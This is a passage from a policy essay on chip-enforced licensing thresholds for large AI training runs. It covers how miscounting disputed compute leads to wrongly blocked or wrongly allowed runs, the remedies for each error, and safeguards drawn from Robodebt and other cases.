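Suppose a law requires a licence to train a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, and chips enforce it by blocking any unlicensed run that would exceed the limit. (California and the EU require no such licence.) A developer without a licence uses 8 × 10^24 FLOP to generate private synthetic data and plans to use another 9.6 × 10^25 to train a model. The total is 9.6 × 10^25 if the synthetic data doesn't count and 1.04 × 10^26 if it does.

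Suppose the chips count the disputed compute, and a court later holds that it does not count under the law. Our cluster of 25,000 chips performs about 1.08 × 10^24 FLOP a day, so the chips would block this lawful run on day 86, about four days before the end. The developer can save the model, use the chips for other work and finish the run after the judgment. It could also release the model with 96 per cent of its training done. A block early in the run would do more damage, especially if competitors kept training during the year the case took.

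The court can order the regulator to lift the block and compensate the developer, but somebody has to estimate what the model would have earned if released on time. Even after the order, the chips won't restart until whoever controls the ruleset signs an update and the developer installs it.

### A chip that counts too little

If the chips leave out the synthetic data and the court decides that it counts, the chips will have wrongly allowed the run to finish, and the developer will own an unlicensed model trained with 1.04 × 10^26 FLOP. A fine seems harsh for a company that relied on a counter it had to use. The regulator could instead order the developer to delete the model or withhold it from users until it passes the tests that a licence would have required. If the developer has already published the weights, nobody can recall the copies, and deleting the original does not remove smaller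 models distilled from it.

It is unclear whether the developer could hold the regulator to a signed statement from the chips. De Koker describes an Australian taxpayer, Pintarich, who received a letter in which the tax office agreed to accept A$839,115.43, including interest. He paid on time, and the tax office then claimed about A$335,000 in interest. An official had generated the letter from a template and hadn't read it before it went out. In 2018 a majority of the court sided with the tax office, because no person had decided to waive the interest. On that reasoning, a chip's statement wouldn't bind a regulator who had never considered the matter. A statute could settle this in advance, for instance by exempting developers from penalties if they relied on official code in good faith, while still requiring them to comply after a judgment.

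The two errors differ from each other, and both differ from a mistaken tax bill.

| | Mistaken tax bill | Lawful run blocked | Unlawful model trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who bears the loss | The taxpayer | The developer | The public |
| Who has a reason to sue | The taxpayer | The developer | Nobody in particular |
| Remedy | Refund with interest | Lifting the block, with compensation for delay | Fine, deletion or limits on use |
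| Does it restore the earlier position? | Mostly, if it comes quickly | Partly | No, once the weights are public |

Amato's refund and A$92 in interest belong in the first column. But even a wrong demand for money can do harm that a refund doesn't repair. Beach wrote of Robodebt's victims that "no monetary compensation could ever be adequate".

Developers will challenge code that is stricter than the law and keep quiet about code that is looser. If officials correct the code only when they lose in court, their corrections will tend to loosen it, whichever kind of error was more common at the start.

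Delaying the irreversible step can limit the harm from loose code. Petrie and colleagues propose that chips could encrypt a model's weights so that only approved chips can decrypt them. A model with a disputed count could then finish training but stay on those chips until somebody resolved the dispute. The waiting period gave the DAO's investors a similar delay.

### New law, old code

When a legislature changes a threshold, the code keeps the old one until someone updates it. If the limit rises from 10^26 to 10^27, chips with the old number keep blocking runs that are now legal. If it falls to 10^25, they keep allowing runs that now need a licence.

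Petrie and colleagues suggest that chips should have to install an update every three months to keep working. If the update dates are spread evenly, the average chip would apply the old rule for about 45 days after a rule changes. But a large run needs all its chips to apply the same rule, so a cluster could wait close to the full three months for its last chip. Owners also have a reason to install looser rules immediately and stricter ones as late as they can.

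Regulators can avoid most of this by distributing the new rule early, with its start date included. The code would also need a rule for runs in progress. A run that has used 5 × 10^25 FLOP when the limit falls to 10^25 is already at five times the limit, and whether it may continue would have to be specified in the new statute. Early distribution doesn't help with court judgments, because nobody knows the result beforehand and a court usually declares what the law has meant all along.

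Shared control slows corrections further. Petrie and colleagues consider it an advantage that even a powerful state couldn't easily abandon a multilateral ruleset on its own. But if one country's supreme court decided that the chips were applying the wrong count, it couldn't order the other governments to sign an update.

An error that does steady harm costs roughly the monthly harm multiplied by the time needed to notice it, decide the legal question and change the code. Suppose a wrong count costs developers $10 million a month, and it takes one month to notice and a year to win in court. If the regulator can correct the code within a day, the total is about $130 million. With a three-month update cycle, it is $160 million. If the rule is fixed in chips that stay in use for five years, it is $600 million.

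The delay can come from inaction rather than technical difficulty. Beach thought it was certainly clear by 2017 that Robodebt had no proper legal basis. The government could have switched the system off then, but it ran for about two and a half more years because nobody with the power to stop it did so.

### Safeguards after deployment

Testing before release cannot anticipate later judgments, so officials also need ways to quickly find where the code and the law disagree and to limit the effects.

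*Versioned links.* Each rule in the code should have a record of which clause it implements, from what date, and whose reading it follows. For synthetic data, the record might cite Recital 111, the annex to the Commission's guidelines and the date of each. If a court rejected that reading, an engineer could find every program and chip that depended on it and list the past verdicts to reopen. New South Wales has built part of such a system. Mohun and Roberts report that a state team put the encoded rules for each piece of legislation or regulation in a separate module and planned a tool for developers to browse them.

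The proposal that took Robodebt through Cabinet didn't mention averaging. If the government had published the formula, lawyers could have compared it with the statute. Petrie and colleagues want their whole design to be open source so that rival states can trust it. Regulators should also publish an explanation in ordinary language, because many people who could spot a legal error can't read a chip's software.

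*Logged reasons.* A chip that blocks a run should record more than "limit exceeded". In our example, the log would show 9.2 × 10^25 FLOP for training, 8 × 10^24 for synthetic data, the 10^26 limit and the version of the rule. The developer's lawyers could see immediately that the case depends on the synthetic data. Since such a log reveals details of the developer's methods, the chip could encrypt it so that only the reviewer can read it. Officials need to keep records too. Many of the documents about Robodebt became public only through the Royal Commission, and the settlement that followed was nearly five times the size of the first.

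A human reviewer must have the power to overrule the program and should not be its author, for the reason Diver gives. A developer whose run has been interrupted needs a decision within days. If the fault is in the rule, the decision must also lead to a change in the code, which did not happen after the Australian tribunal's decisions. An agency could commit to suspending a rule once reviewers have overturned it twice on the same ground. De Koker also wants agencies to accept responsibility for coding errors in advance.

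Reviewers hear only from people who complain, so an auditor should also sample the runs that the chips allowed. The Robodebt Royal Commission recommended a body to monitor and audit automated decisions, according to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*. IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes the commission's conclusion that automation "removing the human element" was a key factor in the harm. The Department of Social Services' *Government response to Robodebt Royal Commission* promises money to develop a legal framework for automated decisions.

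For a trial period, chips could calculate and report a verdict on each training run without blocking any, while officials reach their own verdicts. Large training runs are rare, and most would be far from the threshold, where every way of counting gives the same verdict, so officials should add hypothetical runs close to it. The trial is a poor choice if a single unlawful run could be catastrophic, because the chips would not stop it.

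After the trial, the chips could block only runs that exceed the limit on every reasonable count, and report runs that exceed it on some counts but not others. Under that rule, our developer would finish its training run, and the regulator would receive a notice on day 86 that the wider count had reached 10^26.
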